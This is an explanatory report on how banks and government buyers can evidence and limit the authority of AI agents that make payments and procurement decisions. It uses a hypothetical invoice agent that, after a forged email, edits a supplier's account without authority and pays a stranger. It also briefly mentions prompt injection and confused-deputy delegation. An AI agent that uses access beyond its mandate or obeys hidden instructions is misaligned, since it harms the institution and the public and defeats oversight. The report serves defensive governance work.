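# Accountability for actions taken by AI in banking and government procurement

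## What it means to account for an action taken by AI

Accounting for an action taken by an AI system means showing afterwards, from evidence, who permitted the action, what the system did and what resulted. Banks and public bodies have always had to do this for their staff, and many of the rules that apply are older than AI. AI agents make the task harder because they choose and carry out steps in other systems, such as sending a payment, rather than only producing text or a score for a person to act on. When a clerk makes a bad payment, the institution can ask the clerk what happened. An agent will also produce an explanation on request, but that explanation may have little to do with the process that led to the payment, and an outside company may have changed the model in the meantime.

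In a hypothetical case, a bank uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. A cleaning contractor sends an invoice for £48,000, and two days later a forged email, apparently from the contractor, gives new bank details. The agent changes the contractor's account number in the supplier register, matches the invoice to the purchase order, obtains a manager's approval for the sum and pays. Three weeks later the contractor rings to ask for its money. Some months after that, a bank examiner, who inspects banks for a regulator, finds the payment and asks who allowed it, what the agent did and who bears the loss.

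The fraud in this story is common. ITWeb's *Beyond the red flags* cites a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals in which 76% of US organisations reported attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025. But because the agent was involved, the bank needs different evidence to answer the examiner.

### Authority, execution and consequence

Authority is the right to take a given action, granted by someone entitled to grant it, and it differs from technical access. Suppose the bank has given the agent a mandate, which is a recorded grant of authority that names the person who granted it and states its purpose, permitted actions, limits and expiry. The mandate lets the agent pay approved invoices of up to £50,000 to accounts already on the register. Only the supplier-records team may change an account. But the agent needs to read the register, and the IT department gave it a login that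 also allows editing. The agent therefore had the technical access to change the account number but not the authority.

Execution is each step the system took to carry out the task, including the tools and data it used. Consequence is the effect on a customer, a bidder, the institution or public funds. In this case, £48,000 went to a stranger's account, and the bank probably still has to pay the contractor.

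An institution can have a good record of one of these links and no record of the others. The bank in the example might have any of the following.

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The signed mandate | The agent could pay listed accounts, up to £50,000 | Whether the agent kept to those terms |
| The log of the agent's steps | The agent edited the register, then paid | Whether anyone entitled to do so had allowed the edit |
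| The manager's approval | A person agreed to pay this contractor this sum | Which account the manager had in mind |
| The bank statement | The money left, and where it went | Why it went there, and by whose leave |

The approval is the record most likely to mislead, because it appears to answer the examiner's first question, but the manager approved only a sum and a name and never saw the account number. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* reports that finance chiefs are responding by moving approval outside the agent and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account, so the agent cannot alter the payment after a person approves it. According to the article, the larger danger is an agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments, because it undoes the segregation of duties, the long-standing control that stops any one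 person from requesting, approving and making a payment.

What the examiner needs is an action record: stored evidence that links this one payment to its mandate, its inputs, any checks or approvals, and its result. From such a record the bank can attempt a reconstruction, which means working out afterwards what happened and why it was allowed. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, calls the shortage of such evidence the Verifiability Gap and defines it for a single decision as

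G = max(0, ρ(A) − V)

where A is the authority the agent exercised, ρ(A) is the amount of verification that this authority calls for, and V is the amount that the retained evidence can support. Both amounts depend on the audit: who is asking, by what standard, and how long after the event. The requirement rises as an agent moves from assisting to recommending, then to acting with approval, then to acting alone. An agent that summarises a loan file needs little behind it. The same model with authority to refuse the loan needs a great deal. The formula is better read as a statement of the problem than as something a bank could compute from its books, but it has one instructive feature, which is that accuracy and fairness do not appear in it. Had the agent paid the right account, the bank might still have been unable to show who had allowed it to edit the register.

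UK regulators are starting to divide the subject in a similar way. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms, plans a framework for AI agents in finance that will cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

### Accountability, responsibility, liability and explainability

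Accountability means having to answer for an outcome, while responsibility means being assigned the task. In the invoice case, a payments manager oversees the agent day to day, but the person who must answer to the regulator may be an executive several levels up. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA expects a firm to be able to identify who has day-to-day oversight of a model and who has ultimate accountability for its deployment.

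A senior manager can remain answerable for an outcome while lacking the evidence to understand how it came about, as a manager at the automation company UiPath points out in TechRadar's *Financial Services’ next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain*. UiPath sells software for this problem and so has a reason to stress it, but the FCA has seen a similar one, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). Some firms started using AI tools before they had settled who governed them, and adding the governance later left gaps in accountability.

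Everyday and official usage are both looser than these definitions. In October 2026, four UK regulators, including the FCA, said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the "responsibility" of the organisation deploying it. They meant that the organisation must still comply with the law and answer for it, not that any particular person has the job of watching the agent.

Liability means having to pay. The payments manager may lose a bonus over the £48,000 but is unlikely to be asked to refund it. The bank might bear the whole loss or recover part of it from an insurer, whose decision depends on details that have little to do with fault. Mondaq's *How Artificial Intelligence (AI) Is Reshaping Fraud Risk* lists the usual ones: whose money it was, whom the fraudster deceived, whether anyone broke into a computer system, whether an authorised employee made the transfer voluntarily, and whether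 the organisation followed any call-back or approval procedure the policy required. Some of these questions assume that a person was handling the payment. If the forged email deceived only the agent, a policy that covers the deception of employees might not pay out.

The company that supplied the agent might also be held accountable. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* discusses a global survey that points to unresolved friction between financial firms and their vendors over accountability, although the established regulatory standard holds the firm both accountable and liable. That standard governs what the bank owes to others, while the bank's contract with its supplier largely determines what it can then recover from the supplier.

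Explainability, the ability to say why a model gave an output, is the idea people most often mistake for accountability. A perfect explanation of why the model accepted the forged email as real would not tell the examiner whether the agent was authorised to edit the register. A bank that could not explain the model's workings could still produce the mandate, the log and the bank statement. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several regulated firms, which have a stake in this point, argued in late 2025 that the traditional effort to trace how inputs map to outputs was not tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex models. They wanted risk managers to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. The FCA has moved some way towards their view. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA's concerns include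 firms that concentrate on explaining how a model works and fail to demonstrate good outcomes.

Explanation matters more when the action is a refusal of credit, because the customer is owed a reason, and that reason has to come from the model that made the decision. In an experiment on credit data, Han found that a routine refresh of the model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, just enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor who has only the refreshed model cannot reproduce the original refusal, and the explanation that model generates does not account for it. Banks may be tempted to give up on reasons altogether. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that in a survey of 300 banking leaders by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft, 63% said they would use a model with little or no transparency if it performed better. SAS and Microsoft both sell AI to banks,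 so the figure is best taken as a rough indication of bankers' attitudes.

### AI that buys, and AI that institutions buy

The word "procurement" covers two different situations. In one, an institution uses AI to help it buy things, by drafting a tender, scoring bids, recommending a winner or checking an invoice. In the other, the institution buys the AI itself, under a contract for a model, hosting or a finished product.

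When AI helps with procurement, the disputed action is a purchase. It may wrong bidders and taxpayers, and the main question about authority is whether someone entitled to commit the money did so. In a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders by the consultancy EY (2026), 19% said their organisations already let AI agents sign and execute contracts.

When an institution buys an AI product, any action the product later takes can be disputed, from freezing an account to rejecting a benefit claim, and the supplier may hold much of the evidence. Most large users are in this position to some degree. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63% of industry respondents run internal workflows on external foundation models (large general-purpose models that other companies build).

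Both situations can arise with the same system. A ministry that licenses a model to score bids needs evidence about the award, which should be in its own files, and evidence about the model, which it may have no contractual right to see.

### Who may ask

Bank supervisors can ask about an agent before anything has gone wrong, because they want to know whether the bank controls it. Internal auditors ask about it on behalf of the board. External auditors ask so they can sign the accounts, and for them a £48,000 error matters less than the failed control that allowed it. Public audit offices, such as the Government Accountability Office in the United States and the National Audit Office in the United Kingdom, examine how public bodies spend public money. A court acts only when someone brings a case, and it decides the case on the evidence presented. Customers want an explanation and perhaps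 redress, while a losing bidder wants to know whether the award followed the published criteria.

Regulators are automating some of their own oversight. The FCA is building an agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale market transactions, and the UK's competition regulator already uses a tool that scans public tender data for patterns suggesting a cartel, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026).

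### How many agents act without a person deciding

The most useful figures for finance come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published on 26 October 2026. It is the Bank's fourth joint survey of the subject with the FCA. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. Of the 105 that completed the full questionnaire, which included the questions on agents, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

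DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown by autonomy:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy: certain actions need a person's approval | 22% |
| Start and execute actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

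The 2% is a share of firms, not agents, and amounts to about two of the 105 firms. The share of firms in which an agent sometimes acts unattended could be far higher, because an agent that executes actions within predefined rules may also do so without anyone looking at the individual case. The human decision came earlier, when someone wrote the rule. The invoice agent would probably fall into the 46% or the 22%. Firms could evidently report more than one kind of agent, so the figures cannot be added up.

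Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive activities such as initiating payments, executing trades or approving customer outcomes. EY puts the share of organisations that let agents initiate financial transactions at 21%, but it surveyed leaders across business and government, so the two groups are hardly comparable.

The answers also suggest that firms document authority better than execution. Almost all firms (94%) had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, and human approval and review before deployment were common, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic review. The evidence looks thinnest for third-party systems, which made up 39% of all reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes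 that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did for third-party systems.

These findings come from a small, self-selected sample. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Burges Salmon, 2026) noted while the survey was open that it was voluntary, and firms described their own controls. The ten largest respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported. Both the mix of firms and the questions have changed since 2024, when 75% said they used AI, so the rise to 86% is only a rough guide to the trend. The results describe the firms that took part, which included insurers and investment firms as well as banks, but no public buyers.

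## How a bank gives an AI agent permission to act

A bank gives an AI agent permission in two steps, usually carried out by different people. A manager in the business decides what the agent may do, and a technical team issues its credentials, which are the logins and digital keys it uses to access the bank's systems. These credentials often allow more than the manager authorised, because the manager authorises a task while a login gives access to a whole system. The invoice fraud depended on that difference.

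Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, writing for the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, advise companies to govern agents much as they govern staff, including by distinguishing what an agent can access from what it is authorized to do. They also advise backing written instructions with technical limits, such as restricted permissions and approval gates. An agent can lose track of an instruction during a long task, or follow a contrary one that an attacker has hidden in an email (prompt injection). If the invoice agent's login had not allowed it to edit the register, neither failure could have changed the account number.

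### Permissions that no job justified

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes this difference in a working system. Its agents ran know-your-customer checks, the identity checks a lender makes before opening an account, for a US consumer credit product. Previously, staff and a rules engine handled about 100 cases a day, and each case took a median of two to three days. In the new system, one agent coordinated several others that verified identity documents, fetched credit-bureau data and worked out whether an applicant needed extra verification. About four in five cases finished the same day, and people reviewed the rest.

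The agents worked through service accounts, which are logins that belong to software instead of a person. When the institution reviewed access, it found that these accounts had permissions no job role justified. Its access system was designed for human employees with defined duties, so a loan officer, for example, would get the access a loan officer needs. An agent has no job description, and the system could not tie a login to one agent's task, so broad production accounts became the default. The agents could do more than an identity check required, which was a control failure even though the review did not find that an agent had misused a tool.

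Guda and colleagues conclude that a regulated firm must be able to show an auditor that an agent could not have exceeded its mandate, which is harder than showing that it did not. The firm has to prove this from the agent's permissions, because a log shows only what the agent did. They propose a checkpoint in front of every tool. Before a call goes through, a program compares it with a list of what the agent's role and workflow allow. If the program refuses the call, the case goes to a person. They prove mathematically that these checks identify compliant cases correctly, assuming that every call passes through the checkpoint and that the lists are right. If an administrator gives a role too many permissions, the checkpoint will allow calls that it should refuse.

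The study is a retrospective account of one deployment, written by people who worked on it. The institution is unnamed, its audit records are confidential, and the study does not report how many permissions were unjustified or how long they lasted. It is therefore decent evidence that the problem occurs in regulated lending, but it does not show how common the problem is.

Guda and colleagues go further for the European Union. They argue that an institution breaches the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, as soon as an agent in a high-risk system can reach tools beyond those covered by the system's instructions for use, even if it never uses them. The provision they cite requires "appropriate technical and organizational measures" to keep use within the instructions, so a regulator might accept safeguards other than narrower access. For systems that assess creditworthiness, these duties apply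 from 2 December 2027.

### Writing the mandate

In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued its examiners a framework that describes what a mandate might contain. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC suggests that a bank may document what an agent is and is not designed to do, who or what may invoke it, which data and systems it may access, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. The bank would do this before deploying the agent and again after any material change.

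The purpose comes first because the other terms depend on it. The OCC suggests stating boundaries that someone can test. An examiner can compare "pays approved invoices from suppliers on the register" with the payments, but has no way to check "helps accounts payable work faster".

The bank then specifies which actions the agent may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take. Mayer Brown gives the example of a customer service agent that may answer account inquiries and schedule appointments but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability for a claim. If an outside provider operates the agent, the firm advises putting the same terms in the contract and keeping them consistent with the bank's own inventory of AI uses.

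A limit on each payment does not cap an agent's total spending. An agent that may pay up to £50,000 per invoice can still pay twenty invoices of £49,000 in a morning, a total of £980,000, so the mandate also needs a daily limit and perhaps a cap on the number of payments an hour. Limits on data can also allow too much. An agent that needs one email thread may receive access to the whole mailbox, because that is how the connection to the mail system works.

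*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design in which every grant of authority expires. Long-running work can continue only if the grant is renewed, and each renewal leaves a record. A bank that adopted this design would have to decide periodically whether it still wanted the agent to have that authority.

An expiry date does not help when the rules change before it arrives. In the deployment that Guda and colleagues describe, the compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the reviewer who released policies to the agents had not yet approved the new version. The agents kept requiring the check until internal audit noticed. Guda and colleagues suggest sending affected cases to a person while a new version awaits approval.

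The mandate also names an owner and sets the thresholds at which the agent must stop and refer the matter upward. (Whether the person who receives the referral exercises real oversight is a separate question.) For the invoice agent, the finished document might contain these terms:

| Term | Possible entry | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay approved invoices from suppliers on the register | Match each payment to an invoice and a register entry |
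| Actions | Read the register, match invoices to orders, release approved payments; never edit a supplier's record | Try to edit a record with the agent's login |
| Money | £50,000 per invoice, £400,000 a day | Submit an invoice for £50,001 |
| Data | Suppliers, orders and invoices; no payroll | Try to open a payroll file with the agent's login |
| Expiry | 31 March, unless the owner renews | Run the agent on 1 April |
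| Owner | The head of accounts payable | Ask that person what the agent may do |
| Referral | Any invoice with bank details that differ from the register | Submit an invoice with new details |

The technical team can then build permissions to match. Two of the tests use the agent's login directly, because an agent that refuses to open a payroll file may still have access to it.

Under the OCC's framework, examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the outcome looks reasonable. Suppose the invoice agent had noticed a typing error in a supplier's account number, corrected it and paid the right company. It would still have edited a record without authority, and a fraudster could have exploited the same access.

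A mandate also effectively lapses when the use changes. The OCC gives the example of a use approved for internal research, which may warrant another review before it affects customers or decisions. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that a change in an agent's authority or access can materially alter its risk even when the underlying model stays the same. A bank that reviews its agents only when the supplier releases a new model would miss such a change.

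### When authority passes through several hands

Nobody can grant authority they do not have. If the head of accounts payable may approve only up to £30,000, someone more senior must grant an agent a mandate for £50,000. By the same principle, when several people have a say in what an agent may do, it may do only what all of them allow.

Suppose a small business asks its bank to pay its bills. The customer allows payments of up to $10,000. The bank employee who handles the account may send up to $5,000, and gives an agent the task of paying this month's bills up to $2,000 each. The agent's limit is

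min($10,000, $5,000, $2,000) = $2,000

The rule covers payees and dates as well as amounts:

| | Customer allows | Employee may do | Task covers | Agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payment | $10,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Payees | Power, water, insurance | Power, water | Power, insurance | Power |
| Valid until | 31 December | 30 June | 15 May | 15 May |

The agent may not pay a $900 insurance bill, even though the amount is under every limit, because the employee could not have paid it either. A $3,000 power bill is within the employee's authority but outside the task, so the agent must refer it. If the employee had carelessly written a limit of $8,000 into the task, the agent's limit would still have been $5,000.

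This is harder to enforce with more than one agent. The employee might give the task to a planning agent, which passes the payment to a payments agent that serves the whole department and whose login allows payments of up to $50,000. According to Tallam, existing authorisation software typically checks only the most recent caller. It would apply the payments agent's limit and allow a payment that the employee had no power to order. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide powers uses them on behalf of someone who has fewer.

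Tallam's answer is to keep the whole chain on record and calculate

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

where K₀ is the set of things the person at the start of the chain may do, K₁ to Kₙ are the sets at each later step, and K* is what the last agent may do. Each set must fall within the one before it, and no step may extend an expiry date. If every step obeyed those conditions, the last set would already be the smallest and the calculation would add nothing. It earns its place when a step has gone wrong, as it has when the payments agent arrives with its own $50,000 login. An attacker who takes over that agent gains no more than $2,000 per payment from this chain, although other chains may carry higher limits.

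The design may not suit a bank in one respect, because it measures each person's authority only at the moment of delegation. If an employee moves to another department an hour later, the agent can keep acting until the grant expires. Setting grants to expire quickly limits the problem, but a bank would probably also want to be able to revoke them at once. The evidence for the design is also limited. In tests of its central component, authority never widened along a chain of delegations, and each decision took a few millionths of a second. However, Tallam argues for the design's guarantees without a formal proof and has not tested the full system with live agents.

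### Two permitted steps and a forbidden result

The intersection rule checks one action at a time, so it can miss harm that results from two actions together. Suppose the customer, the employee and the task all allow the agent to update the bank details of existing payees, because companies do change banks, and to pay those payees up to $2,000. A forged email arrives with new details for the power company. The agent updates the details and then pays a $1,900 bill. Both actions pass because the payee is on the list and the amount is under the limit, and the money goes to a stranger.

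Narrower access would have stopped the invoice agent. Here the agent has kept to its mandate, but the mandate is defective because an agent that can both change a payee's account and pay that payee can pay anyone. Guda and colleagues' checkpoint would not have caught this, as they acknowledge that it does not detect when an agent uses a permitted capability for the wrong purpose.

Tallam proposes examining an agent's whole plan before its first step, and making later permissions depend on what the agent has already done. For example, an agent that changes a payee's details might lose permission to pay that payee for the rest of the session. But one agent could change the details on Monday and another could pay on Thursday, in a different session. To catch that, the bank would have to attach a warning to the payee's record that applies to any later payment. The rule should also cover every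 command that has the same effect, because an agent that cannot edit an account number might delete the payee and create a new one with the same name.

Banks have a much older safeguard, the segregation of duties. For payments, this is the maker-checker or four-eyes rule, under which one person starts a transaction and another approves it. A fraudster must then deceive or recruit two people, and the second person has a chance to catch a careless mistake. Tallam traces a related principle, separation of privilege, to Saltzer and Schroeder's classic work on the design of secure computer systems.

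An agent that prepares a payment must not have the power to approve it. The bank should give the two powers to separate logins and have the payment system reject any transaction prepared and approved by the same login. This can still fail if the agent uses a person's access. For example, an agent that manages a director's inbox may be able to click the approval link in an email meant for the director.

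The person who instructs an agent to make a payment should count as having started it. Otherwise an employee could tell the agent to pay and then approve the payment, and the records would list two participants even though only one person had made a decision.

A second agent may not be a reliable check on the first if it runs on the same model and reads the same forged email, because it may well make the same mistake. A simple program that compares the new account number with the one used last month would be less capable but more independent.

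The bank also has to separate changing payment details from making the payment. In the invoice case, a manager approved the payment, as the usual rule required, but nobody checked the edit that determined where the money would go.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC issued its framework on 4 November 2026 as Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the US government's new official term for AI. The framework covers national banks, federal savings associations, and federal branches and agencies of foreign banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). It deals mainly with generative AI and agents, which the federal banking regulators left out of their April model guidance. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

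The OCC's central principle for AI agents is that risk depends more on what an agent could cause than on how advanced it is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. Greater consequences may warrant tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent checking.

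The OCC's framework has sixteen components, grouped under six pillars. Human controls and cybersecurity each belong to two pillars. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises each component.

| Pillar | Components | Something an examiner might consider |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Whether the bank has documented what the agent may and may not do |
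| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | Whether the bank could reverse a wrong action |
| Control | Human controls (approval before an action, or monitoring with the power to intervene); cybersecurity; data governance; privacy; compliance; model risk management | How far the agent's permissions widen the openings for an attacker |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Which executive answers for the agent |
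| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Whether the bank can suspend the agent and continue the work without it |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Whether the bank has evidence that its controls still work |

Permissions come up well beyond the first pillar. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* warns that when agents use credentials to modify records or execute transactions, excessive permissions could let an attacker cause significant harm. It advises banks to make sure they can revoke access quickly. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, the OCC also recognises that an agent may run normally in a technical sense while doing the wrong thing. A monitor that checks only for crashes and outages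 would have missed the invoice fraud. The suggested safeguards include rate limits, restricted permissions and a means of suspending the agent.

To sort uses by risk, the framework offers seven factors, which Steptoe lists as the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, the customer or financial impact, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance (where the system comes from). It then illustrates four tiers, which Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets out as follows:

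| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly; hard to reverse; high impact on customers or finances; at least partly autonomous | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds |
| 2: High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in decisions; a person monitors and can intervene; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; messages to customers that an agent initiates; handling of money-laundering alerts |
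| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions; a person must approve; reversible; limited sensitive data | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; agent-assisted research |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action; people fully control it; no exposure of customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools; general questions from employees |

Coding assistants that give general help with code are in Tier 4, while those that help with changes to internal code or data access are in Tier 2. Crowell & Moring infers that a bank should classify such a tool by its permissions and possible effect on live systems, not its name.

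The OCC prescribes no scoring formula and no fixed set of controls for each tier, according to National Law Review, so two banks could reasonably place the same agent in different tiers. The invoice agent probably belongs in Tier 1, since it moves money that the bank may never recover. A manager's approval of each payment could support Tier 2, but that manager never saw the account number. The tier also depends on whether the bank judges the agent by its mandate, which was to pay only accounts already on the register, or by its login, which let it redirect any supplier's money. Steptoe advises assessing a system's actual functions and permissions, which favours judging the agent by its login.

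The framework guides examiners and creates no new legal requirement, supervisory expectation or enforceable standard. Mayer Brown notes that its language is largely permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC says it does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves. Examiners can still refer to it when they review a bank. Several law firms advise their clients to prepare for that, but law firms have a financial interest in this advice because they sell help with the preparation.

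Departing from the framework does not in itself justify a matter requiring attention (MRA), a formal supervisory finding that a bank must correct a problem. Under OCC and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation standards that took effect on 2 November 2026, an MRA requires either a violation of a banking or related law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for material financial risk. According to Crowell & Moring, regulators can issue an MRA for such a practice before any loss occurs, but not for the mere possibility of a future legal violation.

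If an examiner finds a payment agent with no written mandate, the bank has not violated the framework, because the framework imposes no rules. The examiner may still raise the concern, and could issue an MRA if the agent's payments violated an existing law or if leaving it with unlimited access to the bank's money was imprudent enough to meet the financial-risk criteria.

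## Who can commit public money when AI helps to buy

A bank can decide who may spend its money and change those rules when it likes, but a government buyer has less freedom. In the United States, only individual officials who have been given the authority in writing can sign federal contracts, and a promise from anyone else does not bind the government. Some organisations in EY's survey already let AI agents sign contracts, but a US federal agency that did so would probably not have a valid contract.

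An AI system can still do most of the work of a purchase, and it is hard to tell when the system has, in effect, made the decision that an official then signs.

### The contracting officer's warrant

Federal purchasing follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government is rewriting. Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that virtually all agencies already use the new text, under formal permissions to depart from the old one. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, is turning the new text into permanent rules and had proposed eight of the twelve it plans by 18 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *RFO Round Two*. An auditor therefore has to check which version governed each purchase. For example, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) used the old text in *DHS Contracts* (2026) because that review covers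 fiscal year 2025.

Under Part 1 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the text now in use, only contracting officers may sign, administer or terminate contracts for the government. Each holds a certificate of appointment, usually called a warrant, which states any limits on the officer's authority beyond those already in law. The agency must keep copies of all current warrants and cannot end an appointment retroactively. A warrant is much like the mandate a bank writes for an AI agent, except that only a person can hold one. The appointment rules refer to training standards and the end of a person's employment, and even the authority to make very small purchases should go to individual employees or members of the armed forces. An AI agent with a government card number can technically spend the money, but it has no authority to do so.

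A contracting officer can appoint a representative to help monitor a contract. The letter of appointment must state that the representative cannot delegate this authority and may be personally liable for unauthorised acts. Representatives may not change the price, quantity or delivery terms. Suppose a representative uses an AI agent to manage email, and the agent asks a cleaning contractor to add two more buildings. The agent had no authority to make that request because the representative had none.

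### Why an unauthorised promise does not bind the government

A private company that lets an employee appear to have authority may have to honour what the employee agrees, under a rule lawyers call apparent authority. The US federal government is generally bound only if its representative has actual authority. In the leading case, *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), local agents of a government insurer told Idaho farmers that their reseeded wheat qualified for cover, although a published regulation excluded it. After drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court held that the insurer did not have to pay, because people who deal with the government take the risk that its representative lacks authority.

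The cleaning contractor is in a similar position. If it cleans the two extra buildings for three months, it may find that nobody has to pay. Its best hope is ratification, in which an official who does have the authority approves the commitment afterwards. The FAR allows this only if all of the following are true:

- the government received the goods or some other benefit;
- the ratifying official has the authority to enter into such a commitment;
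- the contract would have been proper if an authorised officer had made it;
- a contracting officer finds the price fair and reasonable;
- the contracting officer recommends payment and a government lawyer agrees;
- money was available when the commitment was made and still is.

The cleaning would probably qualify for ratification if the price was ordinary and the work fell within the original contract. If an agent ordered $400,000 of laptops from the first supplier it found, the purchase would be harder to ratify, since a contracting officer would normally have had to hold a competition. The text defines an unauthorised commitment as an agreement made by a "Government representative" who lacked authority, but it doesn't settle whether software can be a representative. An agency would probably treat the employee who deployed the agent as having made the commitment.

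### The official who certifies the payment

US law separates the power to sign a contract from the power to pay under it. Before a payment is made, a certifying officer must confirm that it is correct and legal. Section 3528 of Title 31 of the US Code makes this officer personally liable to repay an improper payment that results from an inaccurate certificate. Good faith alone does not remove this liability, but the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can grant relief if the officer relied on official records and could not have discovered the truth by reasonable diligence. The Comptroller General can also grant relief if the government incurred the obligation in good faith, no law specifically prohibited the payment, and the government received value for it.

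If the invoice fraud described earlier happened in a federal agency, the second ground would not help the certifying officer, because the agency would have paid a stranger and received nothing. The officer would have to show reasonable diligence, which is hard to define when a computer prepares thousands of payments a day and no one can examine them all. Congress has partly addressed this by letting agencies check a statistical sample of payments and by protecting officers who rely in good faith on an approved sampling plan. GAO's decisions allow officers to rely on automated payment systems more generally if they have evidence that the systems work properly. GAO has recommended reviewing such systems at least once a year, with further checks after major changes.

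Those decisions involved conventional software that applies fixed rules. An officer who relied on an AI agent would need similar evidence, but that evidence might go out of date sooner. If a supplier replaced the underlying model in March and the agency last tested the agent in January, the January results would be a weak defence for an improper payment in April.

The United Kingdom also makes an official personally responsible for public money, but a more senior one. Each government department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers to Parliament for whether spending is lawful, proper, feasible and good value. Other officials sign most contracts, within financial limits that the department delegates to them. If a minister wants to proceed with spending that fails those standards, the accounting officer must ask for a written direction, which moves responsibility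 for the decision to the minister. An AI recommendation does not move responsibility in this way, so an accounting officer who approves a poor contract because a model ranked it first still has to explain the choice to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The usual sanction is criticism and career damage, whereas the US certifying officer may personally owe the money.

### When advice becomes the decision

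Governments have faced a version of the AI problem for decades, because private contractors also help them to buy. The FAR bars agencies from using contracts to perform inherently governmental functions, which public officials must perform themselves. Part 7 of the *FAR Overhaul* lists many of these functions, and the permanent rules would move the subject to Part 37, according to Wiley. Contractors may not award or terminate contracts, approve the documents that define requirements, or decide whether a contractor's costs are reasonable. They may help to write a statement of work, assist in the technical evaluation of bids and examine routine invoices. They may also vote on a board that evaluates bids, but not on the board that selects the winner.

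The contractor ban covers contracts for services, so it does not fit AI perfectly. An agency that builds and runs its own model has not contracted anything out, so the ban's wording would not stop it from letting the model approve a list of requirements. The warrant rule would still stop the model from signing a contract. A supplier that runs an evaluation system for the agency is much closer to an ordinary contractor. The lists are a useful guide in both cases, because they separate help with a decision from the decision itself.

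Applied to the stages of a purchase, the distinction looks roughly like this:

| Stage | The AI output is advice | The AI output is the decision | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting requirements | An official edits and approves a draft | The agent publishes criteria that nobody has approved | The official who approves the document |
| Screening bids | The agent lists possible defects for someone to check | The agent rejects bids or hides them from the evaluators | The contracting officer |
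| Scoring | Evaluators test draft scores against the bids | The draft scores go directly into the ranking | The appointed evaluators |
| Choosing the winner | An official uses a comparison of the finalists | The highest score triggers an award | The contracting officer or another official appointed to choose |
| Paying | The agent matches invoices to orders and deliveries | The agent certifies the payment or releases the money | The certifying and disbursing officers |
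| Terminating | The agent suggests contracts to review | The agent sends the notice, or an officer signs for every contract on its list | The contracting officer |

Screening is probably where an agency is most likely to let AI make a decision without noticing. If an AI agent discards 60 of 80 bids because it cannot find a required certificate, the evaluators still choose the winner from the remaining 20. But if the agent missed certificates that were in an appendix, it has rejected bidders who met the rules, and the evaluators have no reason to check the discarded bids.

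In scoring, a small change can be enough. Suppose quality counts for 60% of the total and price for 40%. An AI system gives Firm A 82 for quality and Firm B 79, and their price scores are 70 and 74. The totals are

A: 0.6 × 82 + 0.4 × 70 = 77.2

B: 0.6 × 79 + 0.4 × 74 = 77.0

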